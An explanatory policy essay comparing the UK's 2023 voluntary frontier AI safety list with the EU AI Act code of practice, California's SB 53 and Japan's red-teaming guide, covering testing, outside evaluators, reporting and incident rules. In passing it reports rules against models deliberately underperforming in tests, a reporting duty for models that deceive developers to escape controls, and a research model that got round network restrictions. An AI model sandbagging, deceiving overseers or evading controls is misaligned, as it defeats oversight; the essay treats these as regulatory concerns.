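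Japan also updated its guidance, unlike the UK. The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first version of its red-teaming guide, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024), in September 2024. It published a revision in March 2025, after trying the method on a system that looks up documents before answering. According to the guide's web page, the institute will make further revisions as the technology changes.

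### From suggestions to legal duties

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have made some of the practices mandatory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

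The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the two systems with the 2023 list.

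| Subject | UK list, 2023 (voluntary) | EU Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before, during and after training, and in use | The Act requires testing; the code covers methods, including elicitation | The company publishes its approach to assessing catastrophic risk and must follow it |
| Outside evaluators | Independent testing, with eight instructions on access | The code requires it before release, with exceptions | The company discloses how far outsiders were involved |
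| Notice before release | Tell governments before training why it is safe enough | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold | Regular summaries to the state of the risk from internal use |
| Report at release | Full report to government, shorter one to the public | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Public report, including a summary of the risk assessment |
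| Incidents | Report harm and near misses, with no deadline | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

#### Evaluation

The code corrects the list's biggest omission on testing. Signatories have to reduce the risk that testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or that the model deliberately performs badly. Testers should match the effort that likely attackers would make. For every model, companies also have to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company cannot simply leave one out of its policy, as Microsoft did with biological weapons in 2023.

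California requires each company to follow its own policy, which describes how the company sets thresholds and assesses risks. This spares lawmakers from choosing tests that may be out of date within a year, but the law requires little of a company whose policy is undemanding.

#### Outside access

The code goes furthest on outside access. Companies have to bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search properly and find nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but a company could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

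After release, companies must give some independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. The UK government had only suggested that evaluators be free to discuss their results.

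In California, a company could in principle report that no outsiders had tested its model, but the public would at least find out, which the 2023 list did not guarantee.

#### Reporting

Under the code, companies must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model is released. They can take up to 15 more working days if they are acting in good faith and send an interim report first.

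California law requires the public report at or before deployment, but its definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could try to use this exception for a release it calls "experimental". The argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work, but the law sets no number of users at which the exception ends.

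The definitions of an incident matter even more than the deadlines. If someone steals a model's weights and no one has yet been hurt, the EU's code gives the company five days to report the theft. In California, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, though, California requires a company to report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

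It is unclear whether California's definition would cover the research model that got round OpenAI's network restrictions in September 2026. The model evaded a control, but OpenAI might argue that the model did not deceive anyone or did not increase the risk of catastrophe. The 2023 list has a simpler test, whether the event nearly caused substantial harm, though that is also debatable.

None of this shows that the list influenced either law. The EU and Californian lawmakers could draw on the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks, all of which contain some of the same elements. The resemblance does show that lawmakers accepted reporting more readily than the proposal that a company justify a training run to the government before starting it.

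### The UK's own position

The UK had no comparable law in late 2026, and AISI still could not compel a company to share a model. General laws on data protection, equality and online safety apply to AI, but they mostly deal with how people use it.

The Sunak government had explained why that might not be enough. Its February 2024 paper described an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British company. The tool is built on a foreign developer's model, trained on biased employment records, and it rejects a well-qualified candidate. The accountancy firm would usually be liable under equality law, although it probably has the least ability to find or correct the bias. The government expected every country to eventually want some binding rules for developers of the most capable systems, but it did not want to rush.

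Labour came to power promising such rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a bill that would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Such a bill could have turned the Seoul commitments into law, but not the 2023 list, because no company had promised to follow that list.

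British developers still face some regulation, because any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU has to follow the AI Act, wherever it is based. California's rules apply to the large American companies whose models most British people use. British users may benefit from both sets of rules, but companies send their reports to officials in Brussels and Sacramento, and the British government has no legal right to see the confidential ones.

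### Which document to use now

The best document depends on the task, and several are better than the 2023 list for the tasks they cover. A company with legal obligations should start with the law.

| Task | Start with | What the 2023 list adds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | Buhl and colleagues, with METR's comparison of published policies | Thresholds on which independent observers would agree |
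| Testing for dangerous capabilities | AISI's later work on testing; NIST's second draft for misuse | Tests for bias and other societal harms |
| Red teaming a finished product | The Japanese guide | Advice on sharing information between the developer and the businesses that use its model |
| Arranging outside access | The EU code | Access to whole families of models |
| Reporting on a model | The EU code or SB 53, where they apply | Reports before and during training |
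| Reporting incidents | The EU code or SB 53, where they apply | A broader category of near misses |
| Judging a company's promises | The Seoul commitments and the company's own framework | Subjects that the company has left out |

METR's comparison is especially useful for writing a framework because it quotes the companies' wording, so a writer can see how 12 companies dealt with the same problem. However, a practice is not necessarily good because most of them follow it. The December 2025 version also mentions relevant EU guidance.

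The list's main remaining advantage is its breadth. It covers training data, watermarks, staff who might leak a model, and research on social effects in one fairly short document, while most of its successors concentrate on severe risks. A small team writing its first policy could read it in an afternoon to check for subjects the team has missed, then turn to newer documents for methods.

The 2023 guidance also contains some proposals that no later document has properly replaced. The most valuable is probably the report to government before training, because a report at release comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use.

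The list is best cited with its date and described as voluntary guidance from a previous government. UK Government officials wrote it for models at about the level of GPT-4, before anyone had to test agents that attack real organisations during an evaluation. A company that followed all 42 practices today would still need newer advice on how to contain such an agent.
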